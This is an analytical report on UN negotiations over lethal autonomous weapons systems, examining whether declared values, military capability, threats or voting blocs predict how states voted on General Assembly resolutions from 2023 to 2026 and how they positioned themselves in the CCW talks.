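# Do Declared National Values Predict State Positions in Autonomous Weapons Negotiations?

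## The autonomous weapons talks and the question of what predicts positions

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), and the UN General Assembly has voted on them every year since 2023. Most governments want new international rules of some kind. A smaller number, including the United States, Russia and Israel, hold that the laws of war already cover these weapons well enough.

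Any of several factors might best predict the side a government takes in the talks. One is its declared identity, meaning the values and international role it claims in its official documents. Another is its military capability, or its ability to build, buy or field advanced weapons. Others are the threats it faces, its alliances and the group it usually votes with.

Declared values are hard to use as predictors partly because nearly every government in the talks uses the same vocabulary. At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that human control over them matters. Russia then opposed any new restriction. Austria's delegate also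 spoke of human control and legal clarity, but asked for treaty negotiations. Both governments profess respect for IHL, so that fact alone could not have predicted their different positions.

A government may also support rules in Geneva while building the weapons at home. Creutz (2026) gives China as the example in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. Beijing accepts in principle that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, and its policy papers require human control over the rest. But in 2024 China presented a robot dog carrying a machine gun, and in December 2025 the Jiutian, a Chinese drone that carries a swarm of smaller ones, completed its first successful flight. Neither machine is proof of bad faith, since a person may still approve each shot. Still, China's stated policy and its weapons development suggest opposite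 predictions about how it will behave when a binding text is under consideration.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A drone that a pilot flies and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced it is. Military writers describe degrees of autonomy by the human's place in the "loop". A human in the loop must approve each use of lethal force, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human out of the loop cannot intervene once the system is running. Artificial intelligence often helps a weapon to work alone, but a fixed sequence of steps can be enough, as in Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack that Creutz cites.

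States dispute the definition because it determines which weapons any rule will cover. A broad definition could include equipment that navies have owned for decades, such as guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically, while a narrow one could leave out most of what armies are about to buy. Whether anyone already uses these weapons also depends on the definition. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the AFP agency, states that countries are developing and using weapons that choose and strike targets without human intervention. Creutz finds it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone, and notes that neither governments nor manufacturers will classify the best-known suspected cases, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020.

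The wording has changed considerably in two years. A draft from late 2024 covered an "integrated combination" of weapons and components that could "identify and/or select, and engage a target". GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) required the system to identify, select and engage a target, which made it easier to leave out a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified. Under the 2025 draft, a system still counts if a human operator sets the target's parameters.

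In September 2026 the negotiators agreed on a version of the definition. It covers any set of weapons and components "operating together" that can find, choose and strike a target with fatal results without a human operator stepping in. According to the chair, in a United Nations transcript of the last day of the talks, the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered and dropped proposals based on a system's design purpose or main function. On that reading, a weapon built to destroy radars counts if it can also kill the crew.

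The agreed wording is still disputed. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari objects to replacing the earlier phrase "functionally integrated" with "operating together". Under the earlier phrase, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was therefore excluded, because the battery can fire without the data. "Operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors and launchers, the part that spots a target and the part that fires may change from one minute to the next, and Sari doubts that anyone could say in advance which combination is the weapon. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check new weapons for legality, and under the new phrase they might have to check sensors too. The chair maintained that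 the two phrases mean the same thing.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the earlier draft's characterization of autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a human officer. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, and some participants think they raise the same concerns. A government whose forces rely on a person to approve the software's recommendations can therefore accept strict rules on autonomous weapons and give up very little.

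### One forum with a veto and one without

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and has 128 parties. It aims to ban or limit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, and its parties do this by adding protocols. One protocol banned lasers designed to blind before they were standard in any army, and campaigners often cite it as a model. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

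The General Assembly works by majority. A resolution on weapons is voted on first in the First Committee, its disarmament committee, where every UN member can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and then in the full Assembly. No single state can block it, but it is a non-binding recommendation. Creutz traces the move to the Assembly to frustration with the slow pace in Geneva by 2023. The move has changed less than its sponsors may have hoped, because apart from a series of informal consultations in New York, the resolutions mostly refer the matter back to the CCW.

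A state's choice of forum is not a reliable sign of its position. A government that wants no treaty has an obvious reason to prefer the CCW, where it holds a veto, and Russia calls discussion anywhere else counterproductive. But at the September 2026 meeting that the United Nations transcribed, South Africa gave a similar warning against moving the talks and, in the same speech, demanded a clear mandate to negotiate. It argued that spreading the talks over several forums would risk deepening the divisions between states. India also wanted to stay in the CCW, which it praised for including the major military powers, but asked only for more deliberation.

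The two forums also produce different kinds of evidence. An Assembly vote records almost every country's answer to the same text on the same day, which suits statistical work, but it commits a state to little. Consensus in the CCW produces no tally, and silence may hide substantial disagreement. On the last day of the 2026 session, Türkiye's delegate announced that the country was ready to join consensus, then put on record that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, according to the United Nations transcript. Coding acceptance of the September text as support for a treaty would therefore misclassify Türkiye.

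### From 2013 to the text of September 2026

In 2012 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states at the Human Rights Council to halt the development, testing and deployment of autonomous weapons until international discussions began. Governments thought arms control bodies were the better place for those discussions, and the CCW parties then asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

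At their review conference in 2016, the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It then spent years discussing what the principles require. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026, arguing that technology would soon outpace any attempt to govern it.

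In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a mandate to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project close to the campaign. The final phrase let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted a voluntary declaration work on the same document and postpone the choice between them. The mandate ran for three years, the longest the group had received, according to the briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Dutch disarmament delegation in Geneva. The group's report was due at the end of 2026, though the parties preferred to have it a year earlier.

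The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work, which took up thirty days of formal meetings over the three years. At the second session of 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round. By September 2025, many states thought the draft was far enough along, and Brazil, speaking for 42 of them, called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Others disagreed, and the December 2025 version still opened with the proviso that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole.

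The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the Friday evening, with the report unfinished, In den Bosch proposed to stop the clock and reconvene at half past seven. This is probably why the chair dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates it to the early hours of the next day. The adopted elements include a characterization of the weapons, a statement that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk over a system's life, and provisions on accountability.

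States reached consensus by deleting parts of the text. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the governments that insisted on changes, and says the deletions included references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope also narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a stake in calling the text "watered down", but governments described the same losses. Austria complained that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute at the request of a few delegations, which it did not name, and Switzerland and Panama regretted missing elements. The American delegate called the outcome a collective success.

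By then, 70 of the 128 parties wanted to move to negotiations, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Human Rights Watch, which would have been enough in an assembly that decides by majority. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 adopted no mandate to negotiate a treaty and instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal form remains open.

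### Three groups of states

Predicting states' positions first requires classifying them. In the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), Benjamin Perrin and Masoud Zamani, legal scholars at the University of British Columbia, sort states into three groups using governments' 2024 submissions to the UN Secretary-General, statements in the First Committee and papers for the expert group. "Traditionalists" consider existing law sufficient, "prohibitionists" want a treaty banning the weapons, and "dualists" want a treaty that bans some and regulates others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Creutz uses a similar division but assigns states to the groups differently.

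| Position | Rules sought | Examples in Lieber Institute | Leading supporters in Creutz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | No new binding rules | Israel, Russia, United States | Israel, Russia, United States |
| Full ban | A treaty prohibiting the weapons | Kiribati, Serbia | African, Latin American and Caribbean states; Non-Aligned Movement |
| Two-tier approach | A ban on some weapons, limits on the rest | Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland | Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands |

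The two-tier approach has become the most common basis for discussion. The upper tier would ban weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, such as those that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The lower tier would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions. Italy's list of conditions includes testing, operator training, and limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Supporters disagree on where to draw the line between the tiers. The Netherlands would ban systems that can change their own task or goal without human approval, while France and Germany emphasize an operator's ability to intervene.

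One objection to the upper tier is that it adds nothing, since a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already unlawful to use. That is roughly why the traditionalists can accept the idea. They agree that some uses are illegal and that others need care, but they deny that a new treaty is necessary to establish this. A position therefore has at least two parts, the content of the rules and their legal form, and states that agree on the content may still disagree on the form. Perrin and Zamani define their dualists as supporters of a treaty, while Creutz allows that a two-tier state might settle for soft law, meaning commitments that no one can enforce. Switzerland's statement in September 2026 fell between the two, aiming for a binding instrument but showing some openness to a mix of binding and political commitments.

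The table overstates the difference between a full ban and the two-tier approach. Serbia and Kiribati want to ban fully autonomous weapons and weapons that humans cannot control, which is the same as the upper tier if "fully autonomous" is defined narrowly enough. Creutz places Latin American states with the supporters of a full ban, but in September 2026 Panama asked for a protocol containing both prohibitions and regulations. China does not fit well in any column. It accepts two tiers in principle, favours a treaty only when "conditions are mature", and abstained when the Assembly voted in December 2024. Any statistical study has to put such states in a single category, and this may explain part of the apparent failure of declared values to predict positions.

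### Rival predictors, and what a prediction is worth

Austria, which has a long tradition of disarmament diplomacy and pushes hard for a treaty, fits the view that declared identity matters. But an identity need not favour restraint. Creutz, drawing on work by the political scientist Anna Nadibaidze, attributes part of Russia's conduct to its view of itself as a great power, which leads it to demand an equal voice in the debate and a world with several centres of power. If declared identity is a useful predictor, it should therefore identify opponents of regulation as well as supporters.

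A simpler argument is that states able to gain from autonomous weapons will resist limits on them, while other states lose nothing by voting for a ban. Creutz comes close to this view in concluding that most states want regulation but the great powers with the strongest forces do not. Researchers can measure military capability by spending, by the size of the arms industry or by the systems a country is known to possess. These measures can give different results, since a rich state may spend heavily on its military and buy no autonomous weapons.

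Neither predictor easily explains the positions of states on NATO's eastern flank. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania have abstained in the First Committee, although none is a great power and all belong to the European Union, most of whose members support some limits. Creutz suggests that they are "probably" keeping their options open against Russia, which would make threat the deciding factor. Voting groups may also influence positions. In the Belén Communiqué, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states jointly committed to a treaty, and West African states have pursued a regional ban. A small foreign ministry with no expert on the subject may simply follow its group.

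A fact known beforehand can correctly predict which side a state will take without explaining why. Membership of a regional group, for example, might forecast a vote almost perfectly and still leave open why the group holds its view. An explanation identifies what produced the choice, and so what would have to change for the state to choose otherwise. A diplomat counting likely votes may not need one, but a diplomat who hopes to win over Poland needs to know whether the obstacle is the Russian army, an arms contract or a habit of voting with Washington, because each calls for a different offer.

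A useful theory of state positions must predict them more accurately than the base rate, which is the share of states that take the most common position. In December 2024, 166 of the General Assembly's 193 members voted for a resolution on LAWS, so guessing "yes" for every country would have been right about 86 per cent of the time. A theory that predicted 80 per cent of the positions correctly would be less accurate than that guess, however sensible its reasoning. Nearly all the useful information is in the 27 states that did not vote yes.

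Explaining states' positions requires more evidence, because the possible explanations overlap. Russia has a large arms industry, calls itself a great power and is at war, so its vote fits all three explanations equally well. Cases where the explanations predict different positions are more informative, as is whether a state's position changes when its arsenal or the threats it faces change. Even then, the causation may be reversed if a government that has decided against limits starts to invest in the weapons because it expects to remain free to use them.

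After a vote, a delegation may deliver an explanation of vote, a formal statement of why it voted as it did. These statements are often the only direct evidence of motive, but they are limited evidence because governments write them to justify their votes in public. If a researcher takes a country's declared values from its speeches about autonomous weapons, the predictor and the outcome come from the same source and will agree whether or not values shape positions. A fair test has to take the values from documents that the government wrote before the vote and for other purposes, such as a national security strategy or a foreign-policy white paper.

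## The General Assembly votes from 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems each year from 2023 to 2025, and the First Committee approved another in October 2026. Austria put forward the first three, which all passed by wide margins. The table lists vote totals in the order yes, no, abstention, and the names come from the vote in the full Assembly.

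| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Voted against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine; also China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye |
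| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| 2026 text | 163 in favour | — | — | — |

The names for 2023 come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), those for 2024 from the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). For 2026, the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives only the number of votes in favour. Between 169 and 177 states took part in the three earlier committee votes, so a similar turnout would leave between six and fourteen that voted no or abstained. The headline does not show whether the United States and India voted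 the same way as in 2025.

Twenty-six states voted no or abstained in at least one of the three Assembly votes. Only eight did so in all three: Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Only Belarus and Russia voted no all three times. Some of the other states changed position considerably. Niger voted no in committee in November 2023, abstained in the full Assembly the following month and voted yes a year later. Burundi moved the opposite way, voting yes in December 2024, abstaining in committee in November 2025 and voting no in the full Assembly on 1 December.

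### What each text asked for

In 2023, the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, and to report by September 2024. It also put the subject on the following year's agenda. A government could support all this without accepting any limit on its weapons. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records the American delegate saying that the United States was pleased to support the text because a report could help the expert group in Geneva, but that it opposed any parallel process and thought the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

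Russia voted against the same text for reasons that partly overlap with hers. Its delegate also called the expert group the best forum, and he opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. He went further, suspecting that the sponsors meant to undermine the group and complaining that they had dwelt on the dangers of the weapons and on human rights while ignoring the chance that machines would make fewer errors than human operators. Two governments that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva and did not want treaty negotiations therefore voted on opposite sides in 2023, so a yes vote that year is weak evidence of support for a treaty.

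In 2024 the Assembly took a new step in resolution 79/62, deciding to hold informal consultations in New York during 2025 that would be open to all UN members, international organisations, campaigners, scientists and industry. The resolution also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to conclude a binding instrument urgently, but it gave nobody a mandate to negotiate one. Three days after the vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) blamed that omission on a small number of states, notably the United States, which had vigorously opposed a mandate. The sponsors had thus weakened the text before the vote, and the United States then voted yes. The size of the majority therefore depends partly on how much the sponsors were willing to leave out.

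Eight states that had voted yes or not voted in 2023 abstained in 2024. Six are in eastern Europe, where fear of Russia is the most likely motive, and the other two are Fiji and Nicaragua. India also abstained, after voting no in 2023.

In 2025 the sponsors shifted their focus back to the talks in Geneva. Resolution 80/57 did not provide for more consultations like those held in May, which 96 states attended, and only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. Its main request was that the parties to the CCW work towards completing the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". The text noted the Secretary-General's calls to begin talks on a binding instrument, this time with a reference to the two-tier approach, and quoted his view that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*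 (2025) calls the text modest and expresses extreme disappointment that it did not launch negotiations.

The 2025 text would have been easier to accept than the 2024 one for a government that mainly wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, but it might have been harder for one that mainly wanted to avoid treaty talks, because the Assembly now mentioned future negotiations as a goal of the Geneva work. India moved from abstention to yes in committee, and the United States moved from yes to no after a change of administration. The new wording could have contributed to either move. Comparing vote totals across the years cannot rule this out, so it cannot show that a changed vote reflects a changed policy.

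### Votes on single paragraphs

Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on one paragraph. These votes receive little attention, but they help show what a government objected to. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* that the committee held eleven of them in 2023, besides the vote on the whole text. Russia announced that it would oppose two paragraphs of the preamble and two operative paragraphs (those in which the Assembly requests or decides something) and abstain on the rest. Iran objected to a mention of human rights in the preamble. It also objected to a paragraph that referred to regional meetings because, it said, the organisers of one event had excluded some states.

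The committee held another eleven votes on individual paragraphs in 2025, at the request of the United States, Iran and Russia. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) lists how each state voted on them. The United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs and against four. Russia voted against five and abstained on six. Both then voted against the whole text, so they look identical in a data set that records only the final vote.

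Abstaining states differed just as much. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs and on the text as a whole. Poland also abstained on the whole text, but it voted for seven paragraphs and abstained on the other four. Poland therefore looks like a supporter with reservations, whereas Türkiye endorsed no part of the text, not even the parts that the United States was willing to approve.

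Some of the yes votes also came with reservations. The third operative paragraph met the most resistance, with 135 votes for, 5 against and 13 abstentions. Eight of the abstaining states then voted for the resolution as a whole: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. The total of 156 yes votes therefore counts Japan, which abstained on part of the text, the same as Austria, which drafted it.

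Paragraph votes have their own weakness, because fewer states take part in them. Only 153 states voted on that third operative paragraph, compared with 169 on the whole text. Kenya, for instance, cast no vote on any of the eleven paragraphs but voted yes on the whole text. A low yes total on a paragraph may therefore mean that some delegates had not yet arrived, so votes against and abstentions are better evidence than yes votes.

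### Committee and Assembly totals

Yes votes fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the full Assembly in the last weeks of 2023, mostly because ten fewer states voted the second time. Noes and abstentions together rose by only two, because Madagascar and South Sudan abstained. The Assembly voted on 22 December, so many delegates had probably left for the holidays.

In both 2024 and 2025, yes votes rose between the committee and the Assembly. In 2024 they went from 161 to 166, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024), a short forum post, attributes the gain to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In 2025 they went from 156 to 164, as turnout grew by eight. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025), a tally by the disarmament programme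 of a women's peace organisation, records a similar rise on each of the eleven paragraphs.

The trend in support depends on whether one counts votes in the full General Assembly or in committee. Human Rights Watch called the 2024 result evidence of wide and growing support, and yes votes in the Assembly did rise from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. In committee, yes votes numbered 164 in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026, which does not look like growth. The 2026 committee vote was seven higher than the one in 2025, but comparing it with the Assembly's 164 from 2025 would wrongly suggest that support had fallen by one state.

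Vote shares are steadier than totals because they are less sensitive to attendance. Between 2023 and 2025, yes votes made up 91 to 93 per cent of all votes in committee and 90 to 93 per cent in the Assembly. On this measure, support changed little, although the states casting the remaining votes changed a good deal.

### What abstention and absence can mean

The Assembly counts only yes and no votes when deciding whether a resolution has passed, so an abstention cannot block a text. Abstaining lets a government withhold approval without joining the opposition, and governments have used it for different purposes. Iran's reasons for abstaining in 2023 were much like reasons for voting no. Its delegate said that the text did not define the weapons clearly, that human rights had no place in it, and that the expert group should concern itself with the parties to the CCW. The paragraph votes indicate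 that Poland's abstention in 2025 was closer to a qualified yes.

Poland and Türkiye also co-sponsored a different resolution in the same session, on artificial intelligence in the military domain. Both governments were willing to have the Assembly discuss military AI in general, so their objections must concern the wording or purpose of the text on autonomous weapons.

Most states that abstain do not explain why. Of the thirteen states that voted no or abstained in the 2025 committee vote, only five appear by name in Reaching Critical Will's list of explanations of vote: China, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. The list also has a statement that the United Kingdom read out for a group of states, which may have included Poland or another of the remaining eight. Otherwise Argentina, Belarus, Burundi, Nicaragua, North Korea, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye gave the committee no reason.

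Absences are even harder to interpret because they leave less of a record. Twenty-four UN members did not vote on the text as a whole in committee in 2025, including three of its sponsors, Cabo Verde, Tonga and Venezuela. Those three are very unlikely to have been signalling disapproval. Venezuela also missed the votes on outer space and nuclear disarmament texts that it sponsored in the same session, which suggests that it could not vote. It may have fallen two years behind on its UN dues, for which a member can lose its vote under the UN Charter. Cabo Verde's absence seems to have been unintentional. It also missed the vote on the nuclear test ban treaty, and later told the committee that it had meant to vote yes.

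Other absences look more deliberate. Azerbaijan did not vote on autonomous weapons in the Assembly in 2024 or in committee in 2025, although it voted on the military AI resolution earlier on the day of the 2025 vote. Ukraine, which abstained in 2024, also voted on military AI that day but not on autonomous weapons. A government fighting a war with heavy drone use might prefer not to take a public position. But Palau, Solomon Islands and Tajikistan also voted on military AI and then missed the autonomous weapons vote, and all three had voted yes the year before. Without a statement from Kyiv or Baku, there is no way to tell whether their absences were deliberate.

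Each way of coding these cases has a drawback. Counting absence as opposition would make Venezuela, a sponsor, an opponent. Leaving out absent states is safer, but it would lose Ukraine, whose reasons are among the most interesting. Abstentions and no votes are easier to combine, since in both cases a delegation was present and chose not to vote yes, and the three to six no votes a year are too few to analyse alone. However, combining them puts Poland and Russia in the same category.

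### Why guessing "yes" is right nine times in ten

The 2024 Assembly vote is the easiest to work with because the UN's roll call accounts for all 193 members. Nine did not vote: Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Benin, Dominica, Nauru, São Tomé and Príncipe, South Sudan, Turkmenistan and Venezuela. Of the 184 that did, 166 voted yes, a base rate of 90 per cent of voting states, or 86 per cent of all members. Guessing "yes" for every state would have identified none of the 18 that voted no or abstained.

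Suppose a theory about which governments resist limits on weapons picks out twenty states, of which ten voted no or abstained in 2024 and ten voted yes. The theory also misses the other eight states that voted no or abstained, so it makes 18 errors in 184. The blind guess that every state voted yes also makes 18 errors, so both score 90 per cent. The theory is still informative, because half of the states it picked withheld a yes, compared with only eight of the other 164, or about 5 per cent.

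Accuracy does not show this because predicting that a group will withhold a yes improves accuracy only when more than half of the group does so. A group in which 40 per cent withheld a yes would be remarkable in a vote where the average is 10 per cent, but predicting that the whole group would do so would still make the forecast less accurate.

It is more useful to compare the share of noes and abstentions among the states in a group with the same share among all other states, leaving absent states out of both. If membership has nothing to do with the vote, the two shares will be about equal. The wider the gap, the more a state's membership helps predict its vote.

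Comparisons involving small groups can still mislead. In December 2024, 5 of the European Union's 27 members abstained (19 per cent), compared with 13 of the 157 other voting states (8 per cent), so membership seemed to be a sign of reluctance. In the committee vote eleven months later, Poland was the only EU member to abstain. The abstention rate was then 4 per cent inside the union and still 8 per cent outside it. The gap reversed because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania changed their votes.

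Combining the years adds only limited evidence, because 24 of the 46 noes and abstentions in the three Assembly votes come from the eight states that voted no or abstained every time. A statistical study that treated each vote as separate evidence would count Russia three times and overstate the certainty of its results.

Another option is to look at a resolution that divided states more evenly. On the day it adopted resolution 80/57, the Assembly also voted on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. The result was 118 yes votes, 9 noes and 44 abstentions, so guessing "yes" for every state would have been right for only 69 per cent of them. France and the United Kingdom voted against it, though both had supported the autonomous weapons text in committee. This vote leaves a theory more room to improve on that guess, but it probably measures attitudes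 to nuclear weapons at least as much as attitudes to AI.

Any theory of state positions should also be tested against the simple forecast that each state will vote as it did last time. Of the 18 states that voted no or abstained in 2024, 16 voted in committee in 2025, and 10 of those again voted no or abstained, or 63 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the other 153 voting states. Predicting that the 16 would withhold a yes again and that all others would vote yes would have been right for 160 of the 169 states, or 95 per cent. Predicting a yes from every state would have been right for 92 per cent. The nine errors in the first forecast were Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which moved to yes, and Argentina, Burundi and the United States, which moved away from it. A measure of declared values, military capability or threat adds predictive information to the voting record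 only if it can identify some of those nine in advance.

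## The case that military capability decides

To predict which states will withhold support, a forecaster could start with those able to build the weapons. A writer for The Quint, an Indian news site, says the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Israel are developing advanced systems and "hence" do not want a treaty that bans them. Developing countries support a complete ban. The writer places between these groups countries such as Spain, Sweden, Kuwait and Portugal, whose governments say they do not want to own the weapons but do not back a ban.

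The argument is that states judge a ban by what they would gain or lose from it. A state with a strong arms industry would lose the money it has already spent, possible export sales and an advantage over weaker enemies. A state with no prospect of building the weapons would lose nothing, and if the ban held, its stronger neighbours could not use them against it. On this view, both kinds of state are making the same calculation, so values are not needed to explain why most of Africa wants a treaty and Russia does not.

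Some evidence supports this view. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the 18 states that voted no or abstained that year had been investing heavily in military AI. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI produced a joint declaration that the United States, Russia, China, Israel and some regional powers would not sign. But such declarations are voluntary, and signing would not have required these governments to give up any weapons. Either they worried about where a voluntary text might lead, or something besides capability influenced their decision. Creutz ranks preserving great-power status alongside military advantage among the motives that seem to matter most, and status depends on how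 a government sees its country as well as on its arsenal.

Capable states accept some limits. Péczeli (2024) explains in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that advocates of arms control see it as a way to preserve a favourable military balance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did this for five states, which kept their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to build any. A general ban on autonomous weapons would contain no such exemption. The capability argument therefore predicts that leading states will resist rules that bind them, but it is also consistent with their support for rules that mainly bind others. This makes the argument harder to refute, because a capable state that supports a rule may have judged that the rule hurts its rivals more.

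### Why rivals rarely agree on limits

Rivals have reason to sign more arms treaties than they do, because an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves the balance between them unchanged. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (*American Political Science Review*, 2020) that the obstacle is inspection. A state will not disarm unless it can check that its rival is disarming too, but a rival that opens its bases and factories to inspectors also reveals where its forces are and how to defeat them. Agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

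Autonomy worsens the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire and one that does not may be the same aircraft running different software. Inspectors would then have to read the software to tell them apart, which would also show them how the weapon recognises its targets, and so how to hide from it. Two rivals could therefore both refuse a treaty even if both would prefer a world without these weapons.

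*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the theory to technology with both civilian and military uses. When outsiders can't easily tell the uses apart, inspectors have to examine more things, and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces, each examination exposes more secrets. Agreement is least likely when both conditions hold. They appear to hold for autonomous weapons, since similar navigation and image-recognition software can guide a farmer's drone or an armed one.

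*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) explains why states seldom ban a weapon before anyone has it, even though there would be nothing yet to inspect. A state that is ahead keeps its research secret so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals are secretive too, so the leading state cannot tell how close behind they are. By the time it finds out, the weapon is usually emerging or already in service, and the state is caught in a competition that it cannot win. In Canfil's formal model, early limits appeal only to an unusually farsighted leading state with reason to expect a short lead. Canfil checks the theory against two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and against data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. If the theory is right, a leading state's position depends partly on how long it expects to stay ahead, which budget figures do not measure.

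Some specialists doubt that conflicting interests are the main obstacle. In an essay for War on the Rocks, an American defence website, several analysts list that belief among five common errors about arms control. Another is the belief that rivals must be on good terms before they can agree.

All these theories concern agreements in which states give something up. None of the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons provided for inspections, and voting yes did not oblige any state to disarm. The theories can help explain why powerful states resist a binding instrument, but they are much less useful for explaining votes such as Poland's 2024 abstention on a resolution that set up consultations.

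### Rosendorf's study of support for a ban

Two researchers have tested the capability argument directly on states' positions. The better known test is Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (*Contemporary Security Policy*, 2021). Rosendorf proposes that states prefer preventive arms control, meaning limits on a weapon before armies widely adopt it, when they lack the capacity or the incentive to develop the weapon themselves.

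To test the idea, Rosendorf analysed a cross-sectional dataset, which records each state's position on a ban at a single point in time. He found that states with more financial and technological capacity were less likely to support a ban, as the capability argument predicts.

Other characteristics also mattered. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support a ban, as were states that had grown used to the norms of certain arms control regimes through long participation. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian rule. The result for democracies is evidence against the idea that liberal values produce support for bans. The effect of humanitarian orientation suggests that capability alone does not decide positions, but it does not show that declared identity predicts them, because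 researchers can measure humanitarian orientation by what a government does, such as giving aid, whether or not the government advertises it.

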